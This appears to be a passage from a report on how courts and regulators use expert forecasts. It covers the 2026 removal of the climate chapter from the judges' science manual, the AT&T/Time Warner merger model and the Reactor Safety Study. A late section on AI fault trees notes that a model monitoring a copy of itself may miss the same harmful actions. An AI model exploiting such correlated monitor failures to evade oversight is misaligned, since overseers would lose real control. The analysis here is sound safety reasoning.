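Most judges will never appoint a panel, but they can look up the basics of a science in the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. The Federal Judicial Center first published it in 1994 and now produces it with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government on science. Each chapter explains how a field works, so that judges can follow the experts and ask better questions. Earlier editions stated that the manual did not tell judges what evidence to admit. In Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* (2026), Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, said the manual often explained the wider issues much better than the lawyers did.

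The fourth edition came out on 31 December 2025. It was 1,682 pages long, according to Green Building Law Update, and had new chapters on computer science, artificial intelligence and climate science. In the foreword, Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan wrote that judges sometimes need "a dispassionate guide".

Twenty-seven Republican state attorneys general asked the Center on 29 January 2026 to withdraw the climate chapter, by the legal scholar Jessica Wentz and the climate scientist Radley Horton, both affiliated with Columbia University. On 6 February the Center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, replied in one sentence that the Center had "omitted" the chapter, as Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026) reported. The National Academies kept the chapter on their own website until 7 August, when National Academy of Sciences' *NAS to Conduct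 Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) announced an independent review of how they had produced it. The Academy said the review was not about whether climate science was valid.

### The case against the chapter

The attorneys general argued that the chapter took sides in pending lawsuits. States and cities are suing oil companies for damage from climate change, and these cases depend partly on attribution science, which estimates how much emissions contributed to a particular harm. In their letter, written by the West Virginia Attorney General (2026), the attorneys general objected to the chapter's claim that the human contribution to specific losses could be quantified. They also objected to the chapter's three-part test for judges to decide whether a defendant's emissions had helped cause a plaintiff's injury, calling it "a decision tree for resolving the central contested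 issue".

They also criticised Wentz and Horton's sources. The pair relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and suggested that judges consider whether an expert's view was consistent with the IPCC's. The pair did not cite the experts behind a 2025 Department of Energy report that played down the dangers of climate change. The letter also objected to the statement that humans have "unequivocally warmed the climate".

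Another group of attorneys general wrote to the National Academy of Sciences on 19 February. They pointed out that the chapter's authors had thanked Michael Burger for his feedback and repeatedly cited an article he had written with them (Montana Department of Justice, 2026). Burger represents Honolulu in its lawsuit against energy companies. Schachtman Law's *The FJC Retracts Climate Science Chapter in New Reference Manual* (2026) adds that commitment to a cause can bias an expert as much as money does, and that two authors who had published together and shared a position were hardly a "team of rivals".

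A forensic accountant who testifies as an expert criticized the chapter on methodological grounds in National Law Review's *The Reference Manual Fails Its Own Test* (2026). He argued that it played down the uncertainty in attribution studies and would fail Rule 702, which since 2023 has targeted experts who claim more than their methods support. He also cited the anchoring experiments by Guthrie and his colleagues, and reasoned that a manual with the courts' own authority would be an especially strong anchor.

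### The scientists' defence

Wentz and Horton answered in Columbia Law School's *Defending the Climate Science Reference Guide* that the chapter gave judges the background they need to assess an expert's reliability and discussed in detail which findings were well established and which were uncertain. They said that scientists and judges outside the project had reviewed it, and that it had met the same standards as every other chapter. They added that the statement about warming came from the IPCC and reflected overwhelming evidence.

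Their defenders rejected the demand for opposing views. David Faigman, a law school dean, told Eos that someone who wants to know whether the measles vaccine works should ask people who understand the clinical research, and doesn't have to include the vaccine's opponents. Five climate contrarians wrote the Department of Energy report, and in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law in issuing it.

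Twenty-eight contributors to other parts of the manual argued in an open letter that without the chapter, judges would have to rely on the witnesses and selected studies that each side paid for. They also warned that politicians could use the same tactic against any other field, according to Inside Climate News' *Scientists, Engineers and Legal Experts Condemn Partisan Attack on Scientific Reference Manual*. The American Geophysical Union's *Ignoring Science Weakens Court Decisions* argues that judges have needed such help more since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to federal agencies on the meaning of unclear laws.

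The scientists have the better argument on whether humans have warmed the climate. A judge does not become biased by learning a well-established fact that hurts one party's case. The critics have a stronger argument about how courts should connect particular emissions to particular injuries, because that is partly a legal question and the oil companies are disputing it in court.

The committee of judges and scientists overseeing the manual had seen this danger. Pielke (2026), in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*, quotes emails that House Judiciary Committee investigators released. The Academies had first invited Burger to write the chapter, but in March 2023 the manual's committee decided that he should not be an author because of his climate cases. It also warned Wentz and Horton that bias "might inadvertently surface" in the discussion of attribution. Burger agreed to step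 aside but, in his own words, kept contributing "behind the scenes". Pielke also reports that more than 40% of the text on attributing extreme weather copied or lightly reworded the earlier article, which the chapter acknowledged as a source in a footnote.

Pielke and the committee's Republican majority are hostile to the chapter, so their account of motives deserves caution. But the overseers had identified a conflict and acted on it, and the emails indicate that Burger still took part in the drafting. That gave the oil companies a fair reason not to accept the chapter as neutral, though it does not make the science wrong.

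### Pressure on the publishers

The Center took eight days to remove the whole chapter and did not identify any errors in it. According to Clark (2026), in *Democratic AGs urge revival of judicial manual's climate chapter*, the Center later said it had acted because of Republican threats to its federal funding. The removal therefore did not show whether the complaints were justified.

The Academies held out for longer, but they also depend on federal money. In their February letter, the attorneys general had mentioned that the government gives the Academies more than $200 million, their largest source of income. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered officials to look at the Academies' funding in July, and that the Academies withdrew the chapter a few weeks later. An independent review was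 a much better response than a silent deletion, but its timing left it unclear whether the Academies were responding to the evidence about the authors or to the threat to their funding.

Pressure can also reach individual advisers. A separate 15-member Academies panel was working on a report about attribution science. An opposition research firm sent public universities at least nine records requests for the emails of panel members who worked there, and the scrutiny led two people to leave, according to Hiar, Clark and Harvey (2026), in *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report*. The public has a legitimate interest in advisers' conflicts, but scientists may refuse to serve if it means strangers will search years of their correspondence.

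Republicans in Congress have also criticised other climate education for judges. In November a House subcommittee scheduled a hearing on the Environmental Law Institute, whose Climate Judiciary Project trains judges. The announcement, the House Judiciary Committee's *A Climate of Bias* (2026), accused the project of presenting contested attribution science as settled fact. Wentz had written teaching material for the project, and Horton had taught at its first events.

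### What neutral advice on AI would require

These cases suggest that neutral advice requires advisers whom both sides can accept as independent, and a publishing institution that can withstand pressure from people who dislike the advice. The manual met neither condition. Pointer's panel largely met the second, because Pointer, as a federal judge, had life tenure and neither side could cut his budget.

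The first condition is hard to meet in AI. Many of the people who know most about the leading models work for, and own shares in, the companies that build them. Others work for groups whose donors are worried about catastrophe, and some academics rely on companies for grants or computing power. Excluding everyone with a connection would leave few people who understand the technology. The sides are also less clear. A developer and a group worried about extinction might both accept an adviser who, in a civil rights organisation's view, overlooks the harms AI already causes.

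An agency could copy Pointer by choosing panel members for their expertise in methods. His epidemiologist was qualified mainly by knowing how to tell whether any exposure causes disease, and a statistician with no stake in AI can likewise judge whether a trend supports an extrapolation. AI specialists would still have to explain what the measurements mean, but they could do so as witnesses rather than members. Someone other than the agency's head should propose the members, and developers and their critics should be able to object before the panel starts work.

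Candidates should disclose their jobs, shares, grants and any public position they have taken on the question. A strong opinion need not disqualify anyone, since experts usually have opinions about their own field, but a panel whose members all started with the same opinion would deserve less trust. The agency should also publish the names of everyone who drafts text, a rule that would have exposed the problem with the climate chapter before publication.

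To meet the second condition, the advisers' funding should be fixed for several years, so that a minister or legislature cannot cut it over one unwelcome report. The body should also commit in advance to withdrawing advice only after a review that identifies the errors and gives reasons. Withdrawal can be right, as when the US nuclear regulator stopped endorsing part of a reactor-risk study after outside experts reviewed it. AISI has its own technical staff, but it is part of a British government department, so its independence depends partly on ministers who also want AI companies to invest in Britain.

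Even a panel that met both conditions could not supply missing research. If asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe, it might have to answer, like an implant panel in 1991, that the evidence does not settle the question. An agency would still learn something from that answer, particularly if the panel said which studies would help and how far apart its members' estimates were.

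## The AT&amp;T and Time Warner trial: a judge examines a predictive model

In 2018, Judge Richard Leon ruled on a forecast of television prices with only the two sides' experts to help him. AT&T, which sold pay television mainly through its satellite company DirecTV, had agreed to buy Time Warner in a $108 billion deal. Time Warner's Turner division licensed CNN, TNT, TBS and other channels to DirecTV and to rivals such as Dish and the cable company Charter. In November 2017, the Justice Department sued to stop the merger under the Clayton Act, which prohibits mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition".

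The merger of AT&T and Time Warner joined a supplier to one of its customers. When two competitors merge, a court can start from their market shares, but here the government had to predict how the combined company would behave. The government's main expert, Carl Shapiro, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model of what would happen to prices.

Leon heard the case without a jury, so he could listen to all of Shapiro's testimony before deciding how much weight to give it. He gave it almost none, and in June 2018 he let the merger go ahead. Leon (2018), in *United States v. AT & T Inc*, compared the model unfavourably with a Rube Goldberg contraption, which can at least move a pea across a room. A complicated model can still be right, but Leon also had better reasons for rejecting this one.

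### How Shapiro got from a merger to a price

If Turner and Dish cannot agree on a fee, Turner's channels disappear from Dish, which the industry calls a blackout. Dish then loses subscribers, and Turner loses fees and advertising. Before the merger, Turner gained nothing from the people who left Dish. After it, some of them would switch to DirecTV, and Turner's new owner would profit. A blackout would still be expensive for Turner, but slightly less than before.

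Shapiro relied on Nash bargaining theory, in which the side with less to lose from failed talks gets a better price. He expected Turner to hold out for higher fees because both sides would know that a blackout would cost it less after the merger. He did not expect an actual blackout.

The increase depended on three inputs: the share of a rival's subscribers who would leave in a permanent blackout, the share of those who would join DirecTV, and DirecTV's profit on each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dish has 1,000 subscribers and would lose 100 of them in a blackout. If 20 of those join DirecTV and DirecTV makes a profit of $50 a month on each, the merged company gains $1,000 a month, or $1 for each of Dish's original subscribers. Shapiro assumed that the two sides would settle halfway, so Turner's monthly fee would rise by 50 cents per subscriber.

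The merger would also save AT&T money, because AT&T would no longer pay Turner's mark-up on the channels it showed. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. AT&T, Inc., et al* (2019), Shapiro predicted that rivals would pay $587 million a year more for Turner's channels and that AT&T would save $352 million. After estimating how much of each change would reach consumers, he predicted that they would pay a net $286 million a year more, an average of 27 cents per subscriber per month.

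### Where the numbers came from

No distributor had ever gone without Turner for long, so nobody had measured how many subscribers one would lose by doing so. Shapiro used an estimate of 9%, based mainly on a slide deck that consultants had prepared for Charter, one of AT&T's competitors.

AT&T's lawyers showed that in an earlier version of the deck, the consultants had estimated the loss at 5% of existing customers and 6% of prospective ones. Shortly after a meeting with Charter, they raised those figures to 9% and 10%, but only for Turner. One of the consultants testified that the firm had proposed the change itself after comparing the results of its different methods. That may be true, but Shapiro didn't know about the change until AT&T's lawyers questioned him before the trial. He testified that he "relied on the report" and "didn't dig behind it."

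Shapiro first told the court that using the original figures would lower his 9% estimate only to 8.5%. He later admitted his mistake and said they would lower it to 5 or 6%, which would remove most of the predicted net increase in distributors' costs.

He had also cited a survey by another government expert, which put the loss of subscribers at 12% in a permanent blackout and 8.2% in a one-month blackout. A reader who knows no economics could check this survey in two ways. The first is to compare it with two real one-month blackouts of Turner's channels. The distributor Cable ONE lost about 0.6% of its subscribers in one, and Dish lost less than 1% in the other, although Dish had kept TNT and TBS. The second is to look at how the survey turned answers into numbers. It counted anyone who saw a "very slight possibility" of switching as 10% likely to switch. AT&T's statistician, Peter Rossi,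 pointed out that people who call a car crash on the drive from Washington to Baltimore a very slight possibility don't mean that it happens on one trip in ten.

For the second input, Shapiro removed the 10% of leavers he expected to give up pay television, then divided the rest among the remaining distributors by local market share. The 10% came from the same slide deck. The consultants had cut their own survey result by 40%, and Leon could find no explanation for the cut in the trial record. AT&T's economist, Dennis Carlton, preferred 20%, roughly the share of households with a television but no pay-TV subscription. Shapiro replied that people who leave a distributor because it has lost Turner will probably want to get Turner somewhere else. Leon said this might have persuaded him if the burden of proof had been on AT&T. It was on the government, which lost the point because neither side's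 number was well supported.

The third input, DirecTV's profit on a new customer, was out of date. Shapiro used $1,324, an average from 2016, but AT&T's figure for June 2017 was $821. He conceded that there was some case for the newer data, but argued that his figure was too low in another way, because the existing customers DirecTV would keep were worth at least 50% more than new ones. Leon gave him no credit for this because Shapiro had never put it into the model. *Testing Vertical Mergers for Input Foreclosure* (Shapiro, 2019), a later note for the OECD, reports that the Justice Department had difficulty getting accurate and timely figures from AT&T. Regulators who need an AI developer's internal data may have the same problem.

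Leon had help from AT&T in finding these flaws. The company had the money and the motive to trace every number to its source, and he had to judge whether what it found was important. An official reading an AI forecast may have no opposing party to do that checking, and would then have to ask the forecaster where each input came from and whether anyone has changed it.

### How far the result moved

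Carlton and Shapiro both testified about what the model would predict with different inputs. Leon's opinion gives these results:

| Change to the model | Average effect on a subscriber's monthly bill |
|---|---|
| None (Shapiro's original inputs) | 27 cents more |
| AT&T's average profit figure for 2017 | 13 cents more |
| One large distributor's existing contract included | About 5 cents more |
| 20% of leavers give up pay television, instead of 10% | 6 cents less |
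| All of AT&T's corrections together | 52 cents less |

The profit figure has a large effect because the model's result is the difference between two larger numbers. Under Shapiro's method, the extra fees are proportional to DirecTV's profit per customer. Replacing $1,324 with $821, a 38% cut, reduces the fees by the same proportion, from $587 million to about $364 million. AT&T's savings stay at $352 million, so the net increase in distributors' costs falls by about 95%, from $235 million to about $12 million.

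The same arithmetic does not explain the effect of cord-cutting (giving up pay television). If 20% of leavers cut the cord instead of 10%, the share who move to another distributor falls from 90% to 80%. The extra fees should then fall by a ninth, to about $522 million, which is still well above $352 million. Yet Carlton testified that this change turned a price rise into a saving. The rest of the change probably comes from AT&T's savings, which, as Shapiro's OECD note explains, are larger when more of DirecTV's new customers were not already getting Turner from a rival. Carlton may well have been right, but Leon accepted his figure without doing this calculation, which would have shown him that he needed to ask about the difference.

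AT&T's side proposed most of these changes, and other changes would have raised the prediction. The predicted annual cost to consumers was $561 million with a subscriber loss of 14%, which Shapiro used for the top of his range. The tests showed that the model could not reliably predict whether prices would rise or fall, which was enough for AT&T to win, though they did not show that the merger was harmless. A regulator in Leon's position could have asked for a new run with better inputs.

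### Existing contracts and earlier mergers

Turner already had long-term contracts with nearly all its distributors, and these limited what it could charge until about 2021. Shapiro deliberately left them out to measure how the merger would change incentives in the long run. That is a reasonable thing to study, but his dollar figures for 2016 and 2017 therefore described price rises that could not happen. He also agreed that predictions became harder further into the future. Before relying on a forecast, an official should find out whether it describes what will happen or what would happen without an existing constraint.

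Carlton instead looked at what had happened to prices when other programmers and distributors had common owners. He studied News Corp.'s link with DirecTV from 2003 to 2008, Time Warner's separation from its own cable company in 2009, and Comcast's merger with NBCUniversal in 2011. He found no statistically significant effect on the price of channels, and many of his results pointed to lower prices. The government had done no comparable study, and Leon considered this a serious weakness.

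Shapiro objected that some of the data were poor and that two of the cases involved regional cable companies, whereas DirecTV operated nationally. Leon answered both points but missed a statistical problem. Finding no significant effect did not rule out a small one, as with Cheng and Yoon's study of *Daubert*, and Carlton himself described the increases Shapiro predicted as tiny in percentage terms. Leon's opinion gives no margin of error for Carlton's estimates, so readers cannot tell whether Carlton's analysis would have detected a rise of that size. Leon also criticized Shapiro's predicted increase because it might not differ significantly from zero.

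Under the conditions of the Comcast merger, a distributor that could not agree on a fee could go to an arbitrator, who would choose one side's final offer, and the distributor could keep the channels in the meantime. A week after the government sued, Turner made about 1,000 distributors a similar offer, which it could not revoke for seven years. Leon thought this made the two mergers comparable. If so, steady prices after the Comcast merger are evidence that a merger with arbitration is safe, but they are much weaker evidence about a merger without it.

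### Did Leon misunderstand the theory?

Leon wrote that a long blackout of Turner had never happened and probably never would, because it would be catastrophic for Turner. But the bargaining theory does not require a blackout to happen. A union with a larger strike fund may win a better wage without striking, because the employer knows the union could hold out longer. Leon was also impressed by the Time Warner chief executive's comparison of the change to learning that a weight that might fall on you weighs 950 pounds instead of 1,000. That comparison leaves out the negotiation over price, in which a 5% reduction in the cost of failure could be worth something.

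The economist Steven Salop (2018) accused Leon, in the subtitle of *The AT&T/Time Warner merger*, of having "garbled" Nash. The U.S. Department of Justice (2018) told the appeals court that Leon had "rejected fundamental principles of economics", and added in its reply brief that AT&T had accepted these principles in the past. DirecTV had told the Federal Communications Commission in 2010 that a standard economic model predicted higher prices from the Comcast merger. Leon gave this statement little weight, partly because DirecTV had been speaking as Comcast's competitor.

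The economists Ordover, Sidak and Willig defended the ruling against its critics in *Professor Salop and U.S. v. AT&T*, and 37 economists, antitrust scholars and former officials filed a brief supporting AT&T.

Another objection is that Leon wanted more certainty about the future than the law requires. The Clayton Act requires only a reasonable probability of harm. Leon wrote that he would have reached the same decision if the government had needed to show only an "appreciable danger". His claim is believable for the 9% figure, since a number from a bad source is weak evidence under any standard. It is less convincing for his complaint that the harm would not begin until 2021 and that the industry might have changed by then, because almost any forecast of a fast-moving industry has that weakness.

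In February 2019 the appeals court upheld the decision. It asked only whether Leon had clearly erred, not whether he was right, and a judge does not clearly err by choosing between two permissible views of the evidence. The court agreed that he had made "some problematic statements". Read alone, his remarks about blackouts could seem to answer the wrong question, but the court took him to mean that Turner's bargaining position would change too little to raise its fees. He had also wrongly described AT&T's $352 million in savings as savings for its customers. The court called this harmless because he had not reached the step of weighing savings against price rises.

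The appeals judges relied more on Shapiro's omission of the existing contracts and the arbitration offer than on Leon's criticisms of each input, which they did not go through. Shapiro had conceded that including the offer would take "a completely different model". The court thought the offer made the dispute over bargaining theory largely irrelevant for seven years.

### What happened to prices

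AT&T completed the purchase two days after Leon's ruling, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Prices alone cannot show whether Shapiro was right, because video prices had been rising for decades whether or not companies merged, as *Lessons from AT&T/Time Warner* (Carlton, Israel and Shampine, 2019) points out. Researchers have to estimate what prices would have been without the merger. *A Retrospective Analysis of the AT&T/Time Warner Merger* (Carlton, Giozov and colleagues, 2022) compared the model's predictions with later events, though Carlton had been AT&T's witness and was assessing the opposing expert's model. The companies separated after about three years, and Conversable Economist's *The AT&T Merger with Time Warner* (2023) finds it hard to argue that the merger had harmed consumers.

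Even if the merger did not raise prices, that would not show Shapiro's theory was wrong. He modelled a merger without arbitration, but Turner offered its distributors arbitration throughout. Many distributors also had contracts that limited their fees for most of the time the companies were together, so the increases he predicted had little chance to appear.

Turner made the offer to address the government's concern about blackouts, so the lawsuit may have helped prevent the harm the government predicted. Similarly, if an AI developer adds safeguards after a warning and no harm follows, the forecaster may have been wrong or the safeguards may have worked. Officials will find it easier to tell which if the forecaster lists the assumed safeguards in advance.

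## The Reactor Safety Study: a regulator withdraws its endorsement

In the early 1970s, American officials wanted a forecast of an accident that no commercial water-cooled reactor had ever had, in which the fuel melts and the radioactivity inside escapes. Such a forecast is harder to check against what happens than one of television prices, which change every year.

Congress had to decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. In August 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, told Congress that it had begun a study to inform that decision, according to a statement that Hendrie (1979), then the chief nuclear regulator, sent to Congress. In 1957 the AEC had published an upper limit for the damage from a large accident, but without saying how likely such an accident was.

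Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the new study. Sixty people worked on it over three years, and it cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975, published the final version that October. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, is probably the closest precedent for officials using a forecast of a rare technological catastrophe.

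### From failed valves to a melted core

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it can melt if the cooling fails. Rasmussen's team had no meltdowns to count, but they had records of how often pumps, pipes and valves fail.

The Reactor Safety Study began with event trees. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. To use invented numbers, suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and the emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100 when needed. That branch ends in a melted core once in 100,000 reactor-years.

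The team used fault trees to estimate figures like that 1 in 100. To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with the failure of a system and works backwards to its possible causes. If either a jammed valve or a dead power supply would stop the cooling, and each happens 1 time in 200, the analyst adds the two chances and gets about 1 in 100. If the cooling has two pumps and needs just one, it stops only if both fail, so the analyst multiplies their chances of failing.

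The team added up the probabilities of all the paths to a core melt that they considered important, and estimated the total at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They then worked through 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population to estimate how many people would die.

### The figures offered to the public

The study's 12-page executive summary put a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident in any year at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 2 million for lightning and 1 in 4,000 for cars. It estimated that 100 reactors would have an accident killing 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, the same rate as for a meteor killing that many Americans. The NRC's press release repeated several of the comparisons and called the report "soundly based and impressive".

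According to a footnote, these comparisons covered only people who would die soon after an accident, because there were no figures for delayed deaths from other kinds of accident. But a table eight pages later gave the delayed effects of a reactor accident with a 1-in-a-million chance per year, including 170 cancers a year in an exposed population of 10 million. At that rate, there would be 3,400 cancers over twenty years. For an accident of the same likelihood, the summary's other figures imply fewer than ten early deaths.

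An increase of 170 is small compared with the 17,000 cancers that would occur in such a population each year anyway, and doctors might never detect it. It is still hundreds of times the number of deaths shown in the charts. A reader with no engineering knowledge could find this discrepancy by comparing two pages of the same summary.

### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers install spare valves so that one failure does no harm. If each of two valves fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands.

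Now suppose that a tenth of each valve's failures come from something that affects both valves, such as a bad batch of seals or a technician who reassembles both wrongly. Each valve still fails once in 1,000 demands, but a shared cause now disables both once in 10,000 demands. The chance that both fail by coincidence adds less than one in a million. The pair is therefore about 100 times more likely to fail than the first calculation suggested, because that calculation assumed the failures were independent. The prosecution's expert in the Sally Clark trial also made the mistake of assuming independence.

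Rasmussen's team knew about shared causes and tried to allow for them, but their method was one of the main things an outside review criticized.

### The Lewis review

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially the summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The other six came from two national laboratories, the Environmental Protection Agency, the electricity industry's research institute, Princeton and the California Institute of Technology. The group included both critics and defenders of the study. One member, Robert Budnitz, took a senior job at the NRC a month before the group reported. That was not ideal for an independent review, but the group's report was still critical of the study.

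Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study's method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt, 1 in 20,000, was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were too narrow. The study had allowed for an error of a factor of 5 either way, which gave a range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. The reviewers declined to suggest a different factor.

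Their most striking example concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team wanted to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod fails about 1 time in 10,000, so if failures are independent, all three fail 1 time in a trillion. If the other two also fail in 1% of the cases where one does, all three fail 1 time in a million. The team treated these figures as lower and upper limits and took their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher.

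There was no good reason to choose one average over the other, or to treat complete independence as a serious possibility. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," Lewis and colleagues wrote. They preferred a later NRC analysis, which started from a test at a German reactor that had found the shutdown system inoperable. On that basis, the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed was four or five times the study's estimate.

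In March 1975, seven months before the NRC published the study, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed that a shared cause could disable a set of safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Readers of the study would not have learned from it that fire was an important way for an accident to start. Rasmussen's team added an appendix that put the chance of a core melt, given such a fire, at 1 in 300.

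For that calculation they assumed that the last four relief valves, which failed after five and a half hours, could have failed at random at any time. In fact, the valves failed because their shared air supply ran out. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same formula, a car that had gone 250 miles on a full tank would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

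Other errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The team often chose cautious values for uncertain inputs and largely discounted operators' ability to improvise, although improvisation saved the reactor at Browns Ferry.

### The summary and the response to critics

Lewis and colleagues found that the executive summary was "a poor description of the contents of the report". Busy officials normally rely on a summary, but Rasmussen's team had written this one to reassure the public. Critics of the draft had repeatedly asked the team to label the deaths in its charts "early fatalities", but the team had not done so.

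The full report was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and even specialists struggled to follow a calculation through it. A reviewer from one company counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and found 34 of them still in the final version. The AEC's own regulatory staff had raised many technical points about the draft, but Muntzing told Rasmussen in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400)* that the staff were in "substantial agreement" that the risk was very low.

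Some of the team's replies to critics had weaknesses that a non-engineer could have noticed. To defend fault trees, the team cited 50 cases in which the predicted failure rate was within a factor of 4 of the observed one. But these cases involved simple devices, such as meters and switches, where the answer depended on a single part whose failure rate was already known, so this backtest provided little evidence about the method's accuracy for a whole reactor. The team also wrote that radioactive strontium reaching a river through groundwater would stay well below the legal limit. Lewis and colleagues used the study's own numbers and found that it would exceed the limit tenfold.

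The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry, went further and accused the team of dishonesty. It cited internal memos about quality control in reactor construction, in which a team member described the option of looking only for reassuring data but recommended against it. The review group rejected the accusation, though it strongly disapproved of anyone having considered the option. Frank von Hippel, the group's member from Princeton, dissociated himself from that part of the review.

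### January and March 1979

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings. In the statement Hendrie sent to Congress, it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary" and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It also agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. But it supported wider use of the method, known as probabilistic risk assessment, where the data were good enough.

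The NRC sent the review to every known recipient of the study and attached it to all future copies. It told its staff to find out which past decisions had relied on the study. Staff could still use the estimates to compare designs, provided they considered the criticisms, but no estimate could be the main basis for a decision. This withdrawal was much better than the deletion of the climate chapter from the judges' manual, because anyone could read what was wrong with the study and what was still usable.

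The statement still discouraged people from using the method it endorsed. Tom Murley, later a senior NRC official, recalled its "chilling effect on the staff" in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short NRC history.

On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania accidentally shut down pumps that supplied cooling water, according to E&E News' *NRC historian details 'safe enough' reactor debate*. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The health effects were negligible, consistent with the study's estimate that the most likely core melt would kill nobody.

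Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* calls the study prophetic, which is a little generous, since the team examined thousands of accident paths and almost any accident would have resembled one of them. But Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect the importance of small leaks and human error, so hindsight cannot explain their complaint.

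### How the estimate compares with the record

Lewis and colleagues cited an NRC count of 659 reactor-years for American and foreign reactors of the type in the study, with no core melts. That record can rule out a rate much above 1 in 200 per reactor-year, but it is too short to distinguish 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 20,000. If the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 was right, the chance of at least one core melt in 659 reactor-years was only about 3%. At 1 in 4,000, the upper end of the study's range, the chance was about 15%. Three Mile Island was therefore some evidence that the estimate was too low, but not strong evidence, because it was only one accident.

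American reactors have now run for very roughly 5,000 reactor-years with that one core melt. The study's figure implies a quarter of a core melt in that time, so one is not surprising. Worldwide, reactors of all types have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, for which the study's figure implies one core melt. Five reactors have melted down in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about 1 per 4,000 reactor-years counting reactors, or 1 per 7,000 counting accidents. The two rates differ because the Fukushima meltdowns had a shared cause, the tsunami that cut off cooling to all three reactors.

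This is only a rough check. The study did not cover Chernobyl's reactor design, and reactors have changed since 1975, partly because of the study. In one of the two main reactor types, the study found that the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt was a problem with a check valve, which engineers had dealt with by 1978 wherever it applied.

The estimate may have been a few times too low, which is reasonably close for an event that had never happened. The NRC was still right to stop relying on it, because nobody in 1979 could show that it was even that close.

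### Ranking dangers without trusting the total

An analyst can be badly wrong about the total risk and still be right about what to fix first. If every path to a core melt is ten times more likely than estimated, the total is wrong by a factor of ten, but the paths still rank in the same order of likelihood. The check valve needed attention whether the chance of a core melt was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000.

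Rankings are unreliable when some estimates are much less accurate than others. Rasmussen's team had concluded that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk, but Lewis and colleagues did not believe this. Fires and earthquakes can disable several systems at once, and the team had trouble calculating the risk of such failures. An official using a ranking should therefore ask what the forecaster left out or could not measure, because a danger may rank last for that reason alone.

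The NRC returned to the method after Three Mile Island and issued a formal policy on it in 1995, the last year covered by NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021). Disputes over the assumptions continued, and the Union of Concerned Scientists later objected that the NRC required plant owners to calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the calculations, and that the calculations ignored the used fuel stored at the plants. In NRC's *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*, the agency's advisers conceded that the group's critic had to work from summaries because the full assessments were not available to him.

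### What a fault tree for AI would lack

A forum post, *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, concludes that the case has little relevance to AI, because the study was highly specific to reactors and made a huge number of small predictions. The cases do differ, in that Rasmussen's team could check many of these predictions against records of real equipment. An analyst drawing a fault tree for an AI system would need to know how often a monitoring program misses a harmful action, how often a human reviewer approves one by mistake, and how often both miss the same one. Developers also replace their models far more often than utilities replace reactors, so a rate measured on one model may not hold for the next.

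The last of those three rates matters most, as it did for the valves. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both may well fail in the same cases, and multiplying their separate error rates would make the pair look much safer than it is.

Rasmussen's team left sabotage out because nobody could estimate its probability, and Lewis and colleagues agreed with that decision. An AI analyst who did the same would leave out deliberate misuse, which is a large part of what regulators worry about. Where data are missing, Lewis and colleagues advised analysts to map how an accident could happen, say what they do not know, and give upper and lower limits if they can. A regulator could use such a map to see which safeguards depend on each other, even if nobody can estimate the overall risk.

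## Musk v. Altman: a court rules on AI extinction probabilities

Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 may have been wrong, but reviewers could trace it to the failure rates of pumps and valves. In March 2026, a federal judge in California ruled on probabilities of AI causing human extinction, cited by an expert who could not say where they came from.

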